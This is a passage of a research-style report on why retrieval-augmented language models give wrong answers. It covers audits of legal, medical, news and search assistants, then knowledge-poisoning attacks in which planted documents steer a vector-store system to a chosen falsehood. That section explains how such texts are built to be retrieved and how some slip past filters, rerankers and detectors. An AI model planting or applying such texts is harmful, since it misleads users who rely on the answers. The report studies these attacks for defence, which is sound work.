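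| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

A drop of 1 in its score makes "Berlin" about 2.7 times less likely relative to any word whose score stays the same. The sentence about simulations lowers the score nearly as much as the false one, although it contains no competing answer. The sentence about France raises the score, probably because it shows the model what kind of answer to give. This increase doesn't show that out-of-scope passages are safe, because the table omits how much the score for "Paris" rose.

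The researchers traced the drop through the model. The information the model attaches to "Germany" stays intact despite the irrelevant sentence. But some attention heads copy words from that sentence into the model's working state at the position where the answer will appear, even though the question doesn't call for them. A small group of heads, which the researchers call intrusion heads, shifts part of its attention from the question to the irrelevant text.

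Kukreja and colleagues found that the copied words raise the scores of words connected with computers but have almost no direct effect on "Berlin". The irrelevant text lowers the score of "Berlin" mainly because the same heads pass on less from the question.

To find the intrusion heads, the researchers scored each head by multiplying its attention to the irrelevant text by the drop in its direct support for the right answer, averaged over many examples. They then blocked about ten of the highest-scoring heads in each model, roughly 1% of the total, from reading the added text, but did not block heads that the model needs for reading useful passages.

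Blocking has two effects. Suppose a head's output is P + U, where P comes from the irrelevant text and U from everything else, and *a* is the share of its attention that goes to the irrelevant text. Since the weights must still add up to 1, the output after blocking becomes

U ÷ (1 − a)

With *a* = 0.4, P disappears and U grows by two thirds, so the head stops passing on words about computers and gives the question more weight.

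Kukreja and colleagues chose the heads once, using simple factual sentences, and tested the same heads on four other tasks. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B. On average, blocking the heads recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to the added text. For example, if irrelevant text lowered accuracy from 70% to 60%, blocking the heads would raise it to about 66%. The share recovered was 57% and 59% on two sets of arithmetic problems, 49% on HotpotQA questions with extra Wikipedia paragraphs, and 63% on medical questions with extra abstracts. Blocking the top 20 heads, including some that also attend to useful passages, recovered only 31%.

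Replacing the model's whole working state with the one from a run without the irrelevant text reversed 98% of the damage. This is not useful in practice, because a system that knew which text was irrelevant could delete it.

Blocking heads requires access to the model's internals, so a customer who uses a model through a company's interface can't do it. The four models were also base models, which have not had the further training that teaches a chat assistant to follow instructions. The method targets text that contains no answer and deliberately leaves active the heads that process useful passages. Those heads would probably also pick up the $10.00 from a false passage about California in 2015.

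## Documented failures in law, medicine, news and web search

Most of the systems below are products that retrieved their own text, whereas researchers supplied the wrong passages in the previous section's experiments. Some of the evidence comes from audits, in which researchers asked a system a fixed set of questions and counted the errors. The rest consists of individual wrong answers that users or reporters noticed, which show that an error can happen but not how often.

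Few operators disclose how their systems search, so most of these failures can't count as evidence about vector stores in particular.

| System | Evidence | How it finds text |
|---|---|---|
| Three legal research tools, 2024 | Audit, 202 questions | Retrieval from the vendors' databases, details mostly undisclosed |
| Medical question answering, 2026 | Laboratory test, 500 questions | Vector store |
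| ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, 2025 | Audit, 2,709 answers | Web sources, search method not known |
| Google's AI Overviews, 2024 and 2026 | Single answers | Google's web ranking |
| America.gov, 2026 | Single answers | Not known |

### Legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell tools that answer lawyers' legal questions from the companies' own databases. Both presented retrieval as a remedy for hallucinations, the false statements that language models invent. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive put the hallucination rate at "nearly zero".

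Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims with 202 questions, which they registered in advance so that they could not select the ones the tools got wrong. There were 80 general research questions, 70 that depended on a date or jurisdiction, 30 that asked for simple facts and 22 that contained a mistaken premise. They graded the answers by hand, calling an answer hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, and incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for a correct claim. The table gives the results as percentages.

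| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42 | 25 | 33 |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20 | 62 | 17 |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without any documents. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to include a false statement.

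Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts. It relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term that sounds similar. They also asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not exist. It named *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by a different judge. They suspect that the case's embedding was close to the question's because the plaintiff was called Luther and the short text uses the word "judge" nine times. That would be a failure of vector search, but LexisNexis has not published enough about its method to confirm it.

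A tool could also retrieve the right documents and still answer incorrectly. Ask Practical Law AI was asked when the "undue burden" standard applies in abortion cases and answered as if the standard were still in force. The US Supreme Court abandoned it in 2022, and all three articles the tool cited discussed the change. Lexis+ AI made the same mistake in a preliminary test, but it cited a valid case that described the old standard, so a lawyer who checked only whether the case was still valid would have found nothing wrong.

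The researchers could see which documents each tool retrieved but not which passages the model received, so they partly inferred the causes. The table shows the percentage of each tool's hallucinated answers to which each cause contributed. Some answers had several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47 | 20 | 34 |
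| The source came from the wrong court, place, law or time | 38 | 23 | 34 |
| The model misread the text or reasoned badly | 28 | 61 | 49 |
| The model agreed with the user's mistake | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw, whose results often looked relevant. Westlaw also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system adds citations after it has written the answer and suppresses those that Westlaw's database flags as overruled. If so, the filter removes the citation but leaves the outdated rule in the answer. Applying the filter before the model reads the passages would be more useful.

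Both companies objected to the audit. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool, so the first version covered only one of its products, Ask Practical Law AI. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) pointed out that the "nearly zero" remark the researchers had contrasted with their results was about the untested Westlaw tool. In a statement reproduced by infoDOCKET, Thomson Reuters said that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for research in statutes and court decisions. The company then granted access to the Westlaw tool, which hallucinated almost twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

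Thomson Reuters replied that the audit included types of question its customers rarely or never ask. In its own tests, which used hundreds of real research questions and had two lawyers grade each one, the Westlaw tool was about 90% accurate. A LexisNexis executive told Artificial Lawyer (*Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, 2024) that the company's data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination than the audit found. LexisNexis explained in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that its promise covered the linked citations, not the correctness of the answers.

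The objection about the questions is partly fair. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and do not present their rates as those of everyday use. But the Thomson Reuters statement doesn't include the test questions or graded answers, so outsiders can't check the 90% figure.

LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the tests. Magesh and colleagues published the final version of the audit in a law journal in 2025 with the same rates, so they still describe the products of spring 2024.

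### Medical questions with a known vector store

*Noise, Distraction, and Mitigation*, a 2026 conference paper by Rahat, Safowan and colleagues, completely describes how its system searched, though no patient or doctor used the system. The researchers took 500 questions from PubMedQA, a test of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research. Their store held 61,249 abstracts of medical papers, embedded with a small general-purpose model. A language model with 8 billion parameters and medical training wrote the answers.

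| Passages in the prompt | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0 |
| The right one, supplied by the researchers | 68.8 |
| One retrieved | 42.6 |
| Five retrieved | 20.8 |
| Eight retrieved | 17.6 |

The researchers then examined 165 questions that the model had answered correctly when given the right passage but incorrectly when given the retrieved one. In 41.8% of these cases, the retrieved passage was on topic but did not contain the answer, and in 37.6% it contradicted the correct answer. It was irrelevant in 13.9%, and in the remaining 6.7% the model produced no usable answer.

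The paper describes these as failures caused by retrieval, but it compares results with those of a perfect search. Adding one retrieved passage raised accuracy from 27.0% with no passage to 42.6%.

The failures may have come from the contents of the store rather than the search. The questions came from the expert-labelled part of PubMedQA and the abstracts in the store came from the unlabelled part, so the abstract that answers a question was probably missing. If so, no search method could have returned it. This would also explain many of the contradictions. Two studies of the same treatment can reach different results, and an abstract that accurately reports one will then contradict the correct answer to a question about the other. This report classes such a passage as out of scope, not false.

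Much of the drop to 17.6% with eight passages came from the form of the output, as did much of the apparent benefit of random text. With eight passages, 59.6% of the model's outputs could not be read as yes, no or maybe, compared with 26.2% without passages and 2.4% with the right one. Among readable answers, about 44% were correct with eight passages and 37% with none. The drop therefore does not mean that the eight passages misled the model on most questions.

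The researchers tried to fix this with a longer prompt containing worked examples in which the model rejected contradictory evidence, recognised a passage that held the answer and replied in the required form. Accuracy rose to 54.0% with one retrieved passage and to 59.6% with five. They report the second figure as a 186% improvement over the plain prompt's 20.8%. Without a breakdown of the readable answers, the gain doesn't show how much better the model became at ignoring wrong passages.

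Rahat and colleagues also note that they tested only one model on one type of question, and that no medical expert checked how they sorted the failures. They plan to repeat the test with newer embedding models and rerankers.

### News answers from four assistants

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised the largest of these audits. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions in May and June 2025. Each prompt included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists graded 2,709 answers in 14 languages.

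They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Problems with sources, such as a link that did not support the claim, were the most common (31% of answers), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly with sources, while the other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37%. The rate also varied by question. Excluding problems with sources, 47% of the answers about the number of deaths in the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup.

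Outdated information was among the most common errors. When the BBC asked whether people should worry about bird flu, Copilot answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Its source was a BBC article from 2006, which was almost 20 years old. In this case, a date filter would have removed the article.

Asked "Who is the Pope?" at the end of May 2025, Copilot cited the Dutch Wikipedia article on Pope Francis and gave the correct date of his death, 21 April, but still named him as the current pope. Copilot had retrieved the right information but used it wrongly, so a filter would not have helped. ChatGPT also named Francis when answering in Swedish, but it linked to an unrelated Wikipedia page about the Finnish broadcaster Yle, so its answer may have come from the model's training.

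Gemini once treated a comedy segment from Radio France as a news report. The link Gemini gave led to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information in the answer.

The assistants almost never abstained. Including questions that individual broadcasters had added, they declined to answer 17 of 3,113, or 0.5%.

The audit has two weaknesses. Journalists judged how well the assistants had handled work by the journalists' own employers, and these broadcasters have an interest in the outcome because they call for more control over how AI companies use their content. The instruction to prefer one broadcaster's reporting may also have caused some of the sourcing problems, if that broadcaster had published little on the subject. Neither weakness affects plain errors such as naming the wrong pope.

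The broadcasters called on the AI companies to publish error rates for each language and market. The BBC's results from this study and an earlier one suggest that the assistants had already improved. The share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% of 362 in December 2024 to 37% of 237 in mid-2025. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the earlier study used different questions and paid versions of some assistants.

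According to the German broadcaster DW's page *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the organisers were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No repeat seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and the companies have since replaced the models behind these answers.

### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are short answers that a Google language model writes above the ordinary search results. Google announced them for all US users in May 2024, and within about two weeks people were sharing absurd examples. Digital Trends reported that a search for how many rocks a person should eat produced a recommendation of one to three a day. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* confirmed the answer and traced it to *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. Another Overview suggested nontoxic glue in response to the search "cheese not sticking to pizza".

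Google explained in a blog post why its AI Overviews had given bad advice about eating rocks and using glue. Almost nobody had asked about eating rocks before, and few serious pages discuss it. A geological software company had republished a satirical article on the subject, which became one of the few pages to address the question. The search found that page, and the model repeated its advice and linked to it. The advice about glue came from a joke on a discussion forum.

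The model thus stayed close to its source, and the error was using a joke as a source. Google's system draws on its web ranking, and the post mentions no vector store, but the same thing can happen with one. If only one document in a company's store mentions a subject, a search on that subject will return it, even if it is a parody from the staff newsletter.

Google made more than a dozen changes. It improved detection of nonsensical questions, limited the use of satire and potentially misleading forum posts, and stopped showing Overviews for some types of search. It also said that many of the shared screenshots were fake, including ones about smoking in pregnancy. Google reported that fewer than one in 7 million searches produced an Overview that broke its content policies, for example with harmful or obscene text. It gave no error rate for ordinary mistakes, saying only that accuracy was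 similar to that of an older search feature.

The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (January 2026) reported that a Google AI Overview had told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Slashdot's summary of the investigation, *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm*, notes that patients should do the opposite, and that following the advice could leave them less able to tolerate chemotherapy or surgery. We can't tell from the answer alone whether the search returned the wrong page or the model misinterpreted the right one.

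A search for the normal range of liver blood tests produced a list of numbers that did not account for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. The numbers may be correct for the group they describe but may not apply to the reader, who could mistake an abnormal result for a healthy one.

Google then removed some of the health summaries (Gregory, 2026, *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*). Searches for the normal range of liver blood tests and of liver function tests both lost their AI Overviews, according to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation*. A Google spokesperson declined to discuss individual removals but said the company acts when summaries lack context. Slightly reworded versions of the same searches could still produce an Overview, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients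 When Medical Advice Matters Most*.

Google wrote in 2024 that it does not simply fix searches one by one, but the removals in January 2026 appear to do just that. Blocking fixed wording is a weak defence for any system that matches by meaning. Neither the 2024 reports nor the 2026 reports are based on a sample of searches, so they can't show whether AI Overviews became more or less reliable in between.

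### A government chatbot

The US government launched a chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026 to make federal information easier to find. Within hours, Raw Story's *Trump's ‘woke’ government chatbot sparks mockery hours after launch for 'betraying' him* (2026) reported that the chatbot had called Donald Trump, the sitting president, "former President Donald J. Trump" when asked about the presidency.

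That description was correct from January 2021 to January 2025. It could have come from an old document in the collection or from a model that had learned mostly from text of those years. These causes need different fixes, since deleting old documents would not change what the model learned in training. The published answer is not enough to determine which cause was responsible.

The chatbot at first contradicted several of Trump's false claims, including the claim that he won the 2020 election. Within two days, it stopped answering certain political questions, such as those about past elections, but still corrected other claims, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (1 October 2026). The change led to speculation that the administration had intervened.

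An operator can produce such a change by removing documents, rewriting the model's instructions or blocking certain subjects, and users see only the new answers. Magesh and colleagues had the same difficulty with Lexis+ AI, whose answers changed while they were testing it. Anyone who reports an error in a live system therefore needs to save the question, answer, links and date.

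## Documents planted to mislead the model

Many vector stores contain text written by outsiders. A company may index a wiki that anyone can edit, support tickets filed by customers, or pages scraped from the web. An attacker who can add text to the store can influence the answers without access to the model or the prompt, because the model treats retrieved text as evidence. Security researchers call this attack knowledge poisoning.

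Planting text in a collection can be easy. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, and notes that an employee could insert text into a company's private collection. Collections of official rules are also vulnerable. Their operators gather rules from many sources and keep adding amendments, so a forged amendment can pass for a routine update.

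### What a planted passage has to do

A planted text works only if the search returns it for the target question and the model gives the answer the attacker chose. Zou and colleagues tested both conditions on a Wikipedia collection of 2,681,468 texts. For each of 100 questions, they chose a false answer and planted five short texts. The system retrieved five texts per question, and Google's PaLM 2 answered. They counted an attack as successful if PaLM 2's answer contained the false one.

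| Purpose of the planted texts | Planted share of the five retrieved passages (%) | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only to match the question | 100 | 3 |
| Only to state the falsehood | 48 | 69 |
| Both | 96 | 97 |

Most later research starts from the finding that the model gave the false answer to 97% of the questions. The planted texts took nearly all five places among the retrieved passages, so the model seldom saw a correct passage that contradicted them. The other seven language models tested gave the false answer to between 88% and 97% of the questions, but all eight date from 2023 or earlier.

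An attacker can't always plant enough passages to outnumber the genuine ones, so some attacks developed after *PoisonedRAG* need only a single text, such as the one in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 HotpotQA questions. The false answer appeared in 17 of the 100 answers with nothing planted, 60 with one planted passage and 96 with five.

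One planted text can also affect many questions if the store is small. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026), a single planted rule made up 1.6% of a rule base, and the search returned it for about 85% of the prompts.

### Why the success rate varies

The system behind the 97% had no reranker and did not split documents. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that published attacks weaken when a system splits documents and reranks the passages. Splitting can separate the words that match the question from the false statement, and a reranker ranks passages higher if they answer the question on their own. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) reports the same effect and calls rerankers an "often overlooked defense". However, Nie and colleagues then wrote planted texts that survived both steps.

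Splitting also leaves short texts whole. Most of the *PoisonedRAG* texts have about 40 words, and a support ticket of that length would not be split. *Confundo* (2026) warns that builders who test with older attacks may see little effect and wrongly conclude that their systems are safe.

In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), adding keyword search to vector search cut one attack's retrieval success rate from 38% to 0%. That attack relied on two planted documents being retrieved together, and hybrid search is still vulnerable to a planted text that repeats the user's question. The study also tried 15 attacks on each of five newer language models, and the success rate ranged from 46.7% for GPT-5.3 to 93.3% for Llama 4. With so few attacks, each one changes a model's rate by almost seven points.

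Yingyan He's master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (2026), reports a much lower rate. The system answered 150 questions about UK building rules, such as the required width of an escape stair. With five planted passages per question, it gave the attacker's value in 22% of cases, although the search returned planted text every time, even when only one passage was planted. An attack counted as successful only if the answer also left out the right value, which explains part of the gap from 97%.

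### Controlling what enters the store

An operator can limit who may add documents and record where each one came from. The thesis tested this with a filter that discarded retrieved passages from any document not on a list of registered files. The filter blocked the planted passages without measurably reducing accuracy on ordinary questions.

Such a filter doesn't assess content, so it also blocks a genuine amendment that nobody has registered. When the thesis tested this case, accuracy again did not measurably fall. Worryingly, this was because the blocked text still reached the model. The system, LightRAG, also builds a graph of facts from the documents and writes short descriptions of them. These descriptions carried no record of their source, and they contained the wording of the blocked amendment for 14 of the 16 questions where this could be measured. Planted text reached the model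 the same way.

An ordinary vector store can have this gap too if a language model writes summaries or context for the passages, as some of the splitting methods require. Each added text then needs the same source label as the document behind it. Checking documents before indexing is safer, because then no text is derived from a rejected document. He's thesis recommends a logged process that verifies the identity of anyone who adds a document, including an official amendment. In the thesis's test with forged amendment notices, all 18 answers repeated the forgery.

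Admission rules don't stop an insider who has permission to add documents, and nobody can approve every page of a large web crawl. For those cases, researchers have built filters that screen passages after retrieval.

### Comparing the retrieved passages

Several planted texts that support the same falsehood tend to resemble one another, and Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, use this resemblance to find them. Their program works as follows:

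1. It retrieves ten passages instead of five and removes near-duplicates.
2. It embeds the rest and groups those that lie close together, with a distance limit that it recalculates for each question.
3. It scores every group of three or more passages by its size, its tightness and its similarity to the question.
4. It deletes the group with the highest score and passes the remaining passages to the model.

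With five planted texts per question, the attack succeeded on an average of 0.8% to 8.0% of questions, depending on the collection. The program also deleted 3% to 10% of the genuine passages. An attacker can avoid it by planting only one or two texts, because it ignores groups of fewer than three.

Dahal and Xiong tested detectors with the opposite weakness. These make the system abstain when the retrieval scores have an unusual gap or spread. With a threshold set for 1% false alarms and one planted passage, they caught 59 of the 60 HotpotQA responses that contained the false answer. With five planted passages, they caught none of 96, probably because all five score about equally high and leave no gap to detect. An operator doesn't know how many texts an attacker will plant, so testing with only one number of planted texts gives little evidence of how well a detector will work.

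Genuine passages also agree with one another. The method in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) flags a set of passages if the same few words in several of them strongly influence the model's answer. It raised false alarms for 13% of ordinary questions, but for 39% when at least three genuine passages supported the right answer. The second figure is based on only 17 questions. Several official pages that give California's 2015 minimum wage as $9.00 could also trigger a false alarm.

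Filtering out unusual passages can also remove genuine ones. In *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026), a filter removed genuine descriptions of rare computer attacks because they differed from the rest of the collection. The full defence, which included this filter, did not restore the system's accuracy at any level of poisoning.

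*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines several checks. One groups the passages with a second embedding model and keeps the largest group. Another removes passages that begin with nearly the same words as the question. A third uses a language model to judge whether a passage contradicts the model's existing knowledge. Applying the first two checks, and the third only when they disagreed, cut the attack's success rate on three collections from 67% to 3%, 87% to 14% and 64% to 4%.

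When the attacker knew about the defence and reworded the planted texts, the attack succeeded on 32% of questions from one collection. Running the third check on every question lowered the success rate to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. That check depends on what the model learned in training, so it can't help much with private documents. The main tests used 100 questions per collection, one search model and GPT-3.5.

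### Good rankings and failed thresholds

In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) examined 21 published evaluations of defences against planted documents. At least eight used planted texts that contained the target question word for word, as the *PoisonedRAG* texts do. A filter can do well on these tests just by detecting the copied question. Twelve of the 21 did not report a false-alarm rate at the threshold the defence would use.

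To see how much the copied question mattered, Kumar and Sahaym deleted it from the *PoisonedRAG* texts and changed nothing else. The search still returned 93% of these texts for their target questions. The table gives the share of planted passages that each of four filters missed before and after the deletion, and how many genuine passages each filter removed after it.

| Filter | What it checks | Missed, original texts (%) | Missed, question deleted (%) | Genuine passages removed (%) |
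|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | Wording and similarity to the question | 19.1 | 76.3 | 6.1 |
| TrustRAG, first stage | Groups of similar passages | 0.0 | 7.0 | 15.3 |
| RAGDefender | Groups of similar passages | 4.5 | 17.2 | 11.7 |
| ReliabilityRAG | Contradictions between passages | 93.5 | 86.6 | 38.8 |

TrustRAG and RAGDefender held up better because the five planted texts for each question still resembled one another. But removing planted passages doesn't bring back the right one. When Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's own code on the top five results for the original texts, it left the model with no passages for 84 of 100 questions, because the planted texts usually filled all five places.

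RAGuard's AUC also fell, from 0.953 to 0.758. AUC measures only how reliably the filter ranks planted passages as more suspicious than genuine ones, but a filter in use also needs a fixed threshold above which it blocks a passage. For example, a filter might block everything above 0.5 and score planted passages 0.9 and genuine ones 0.1. If the attacker changes the style of the planted passages so that they score 0.3, they all still rank above the genuine ones, so the AUC is still 1, but the filter blocks none of them.

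Something similar happened to a filter that Kumar and Sahaym trained themselves. It had learned to treat short passages as suspicious. On medical questions it caught every planted text in its original form, but after the researchers lengthened the texts it missed 98.6% of them. Its AUC was still 0.953, and a new threshold that allowed 5% false alarms would have cut the misses to 32.1%. However, when the researchers removed both the length difference and the copied question, the filter ranked texts no better than chance, so changing the threshold could not help.

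### False alarms when planted passages are rare

Planted texts made up between 9% and 75% of the passages that the filters judged in this study. They may be far rarer in a working system, in which case most alarms will be false. The table shows what would happen to 100,000 retrieved passages (five for each of 20,000 questions) if a filter caught 95% of planted passages and wrongly blocked 5% of genuine ones.

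| Planted share | Planted passages caught | Genuine passages blocked | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 32,300 | 3,300 | 91% |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |

In the last row the filter blocks more than 50 genuine passages for each planted one. If the errors fall at random, about 23% of the questions lose at least one genuine passage, which may be the only one with the answer.

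A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but a builder needs many genuine passages to set one. Kumar and Sahaym had at most 200 for most of their filters, so a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms depended on the second-highest score in the sample. A builder would need several thousand passages to set a rate of 0.1%.

Records of where passages came from can reduce false alarms. If outsiders wrote a tenth of the retrieved passages, including all the planted ones, the builder can screen only that tenth. In the last row, the filter would still catch 95 planted passages but block only 495 genuine ones, so 16% of the blocked passages would be planted.

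Kumar and Sahaym's own tests were small, with 40 questions per measurement, one embedding model, no reranker and collections of 21,000 to 34,000 documents. They also wrote most of the planted texts themselves, using published templates. The RAGuard result is more reliable in this respect because it used the original attack's texts.

### What counts as a prevented attack

Most studies count an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the output. By this count, Dahal and Xiong found that their adaptation of the TrustRAG defence had no net effect on HotpotQA questions with one planted passage. The false answer appeared in 60 of 100 outputs both with and without the defence, which removed it from 20 outputs and introduced it in 20 others.

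They then read those 40 answers. Sixteen of the 20 removals were real improvements, and only six of the 20 new cases endorsed the falsehood. The other 14 mentioned it while questioning or rejecting it. When GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim, the count fell from 35 without the defence to 11 with it. Telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence raised the count from 35 to 61.

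The figure of 11 doesn't mean the other 89 answers were correct. GPT-4o-mini's grading was inconclusive for 147 of 200 TrustRAG answers to ordinary HotpotQA questions, so it is still unclear how much TrustRAG harms normal use.

A defence can also prevent attacks by refusing to answer. The thesis by He included a check that compares each answer with the evidence it cites. Every configuration with this check kept the attack's success rate below the target by refusing 69% to 80% of the questions with planted passages. The check also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by up to 74 points. As in the MisleadQA test, a builder has to consider the refusal rate and accuracy on ordinary questions alongside the attack's success rate.

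### Tracing a wrong answer to its passages

If a planted passage gets through, the operator has to find it after someone reports a wrong answer. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) describes a system that uses the question and the wrong answer to identify the texts responsible, for example when a user reports that the model named Tim Cook as the CEO of OpenAI. This type of tool depends on a user noticing the error. Chen and colleagues' method doesn't, because it runs before the model answers, but it raises the false alarms described above.

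An operator can also trace an answer by hand if the system has saved the passages it used. Removing passages one at a time and comparing the answers can fail to expose planted passages when several of them agree. With five planted texts per question, Dahal and Xiong found 92 answers to Natural Questions that contained the planted falsehood. For 91 of them, at least one planted passage produced the falsehood on its own, so removing any other passage would probably have changed nothing. The operator should therefore also run the question with each passage alone.

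Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) use removal as an automatic defence in *RAGuard*, a different system from the filter of the same name. The model answers once with all five passages, then five more times with a different passage left out each time. The program discards the passage whose removal changes the answer most or makes the model more certain. They report that no attack succeeded in any completed test on Natural Questions, though the method needs six times as many model calls. But they planted only one altered version of the right passage per question. They did not test the *PoisonedRAG* texts, where the four passages left after a removal could still produce the false answer.

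After finding a planted passage, the operator can use its record of origin to look up everything else the same account or website contributed. The operator also has to delete any summaries or descriptions made from those documents, or the false statement can still reach the model.

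## Deciding when the model should answer, doubt or refuse

Filters remove only some of the wrong passages, so a system also needs a policy for the ones that reach the prompt. It can respond in five ways, and many systems combine several.

| Response | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only from the passages | The user can check the answer | A wrong passage leads to a wrong answer |
| Also use the model's own knowledge | It can fill gaps and resist a false passage | The user can't check it, and it may be outdated |
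| Show that the sources disagree | The user may know which source applies | The model has to notice the disagreement |
| Search again | The store may hold the answer after all | It takes time, and the answer may not be there |
| Abstain | The user gets no guess | The user also loses answers that would have been right |

### Answering only from the passages

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested the instruction to answer only from the passages and to abstain if they lack the answer. The test used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with three passages per question and 147 runs per condition.

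| Passages | Instruction | Correct (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved from the store | Answer only from the passages | 77.6 | 12.2 |
| None | Answer from your own knowledge | 83.7 | 0 |
| True but off-topic | Answer only from the passages | 0 | 100 |

The model did about six points better without passages than with cleanly retrieved ones. But the instructions also differed, since only a model given passages can be told to answer solely from them, so the passages may not explain the whole gap. The gap is also only nine runs, and the test had just 37 different questions, mostly about famous people and places. Asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, the model answered "San Francisco 49ers" without passages and "Not enough information" with them, because the search hadn't retrieved that fact. Retrieval would help far more with a company's private documents, which the model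 doesn't already know.

With off-topic passages the model abstained in all 147 runs, although it could answer most of the questions unaided.

Other models follow the instruction much less reliably. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) told 12 models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of 300 questions with insufficient passages, and refused up to 29.7% of 300 questions whose passages contained the answer. Many of the insufficient sets held part of the evidence, such as the name of a film's director but not the birth date the question asked for. Passages that nearly answer a question seem harder to reject than unrelated ones.

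False passages are even harder to handle. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) compared five policies on three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. In the misleading condition, one of five passages contained a wrong answer and the other four contained no answer, so the correct response was to abstain.

| Policy | Answered, one misleading passage (%) | Answered, all passages right (%) |
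|---|---|---|
| Answer from the passages, no mention of abstaining | 58.2 | 91.7 |
| Abstain if the passages are insufficient | 41.6 | 79.3 |
| Reason about sufficiency first, then decide | 37.8 | 78.5 |
| Abstain if the answer differs from a confident closed-book answer | 13.3 | 33.4 |
| Abstain if any passage contradicts a confident closed-book answer | 14.0 | 54.7 |

The models were explicitly instructed to abstain if the passages contained no answer. When no passage contained one, they answered at most 1% of the questions. With a misleading passage, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted falsehood. The instruction did not prevent this because a false passage still contains an answer.

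The last two policies catch more falsehoods but also reject many correct passages. The models' closed-book answers were correct for only 12% of the questions in the misleading condition, so a disagreement between passage and memory gave little indication of which was wrong.

A model can decline to commit to an answer and still repeat a falsehood. When Fasolino altered facts in the retrieved passages, 57.6% of the responses that repeated an altered fact were abstentions of this kind. A program that counts every "not enough information" response as safe would miss these falsehoods.

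### Judging whether the passages are enough

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question *Q* and a set of passages *C* as having sufficient context if and only if some answer *A′* is plausible given the information in *C*. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a system can use it while a user waits.

Context can also be sufficient when the answer it gives is false. For the question about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, the correct passage is sufficient, but so is the false one that gives $10.00 for that date. The passage about 2016 is insufficient on its own. Two passages that give different rates for the same date are also insufficient unless something in them shows which to believe.

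To apply the definition automatically, Joren and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro the question, the passages and one worked example. The model listed the smaller questions it had to answer, answered them from the passages and then judged whether the passages were sufficient. It agreed with human judges on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. They then compared how several models answered the 63 cases that people had judged sufficient and the 52 they had judged insufficient. The table gives the results as percentages.

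| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
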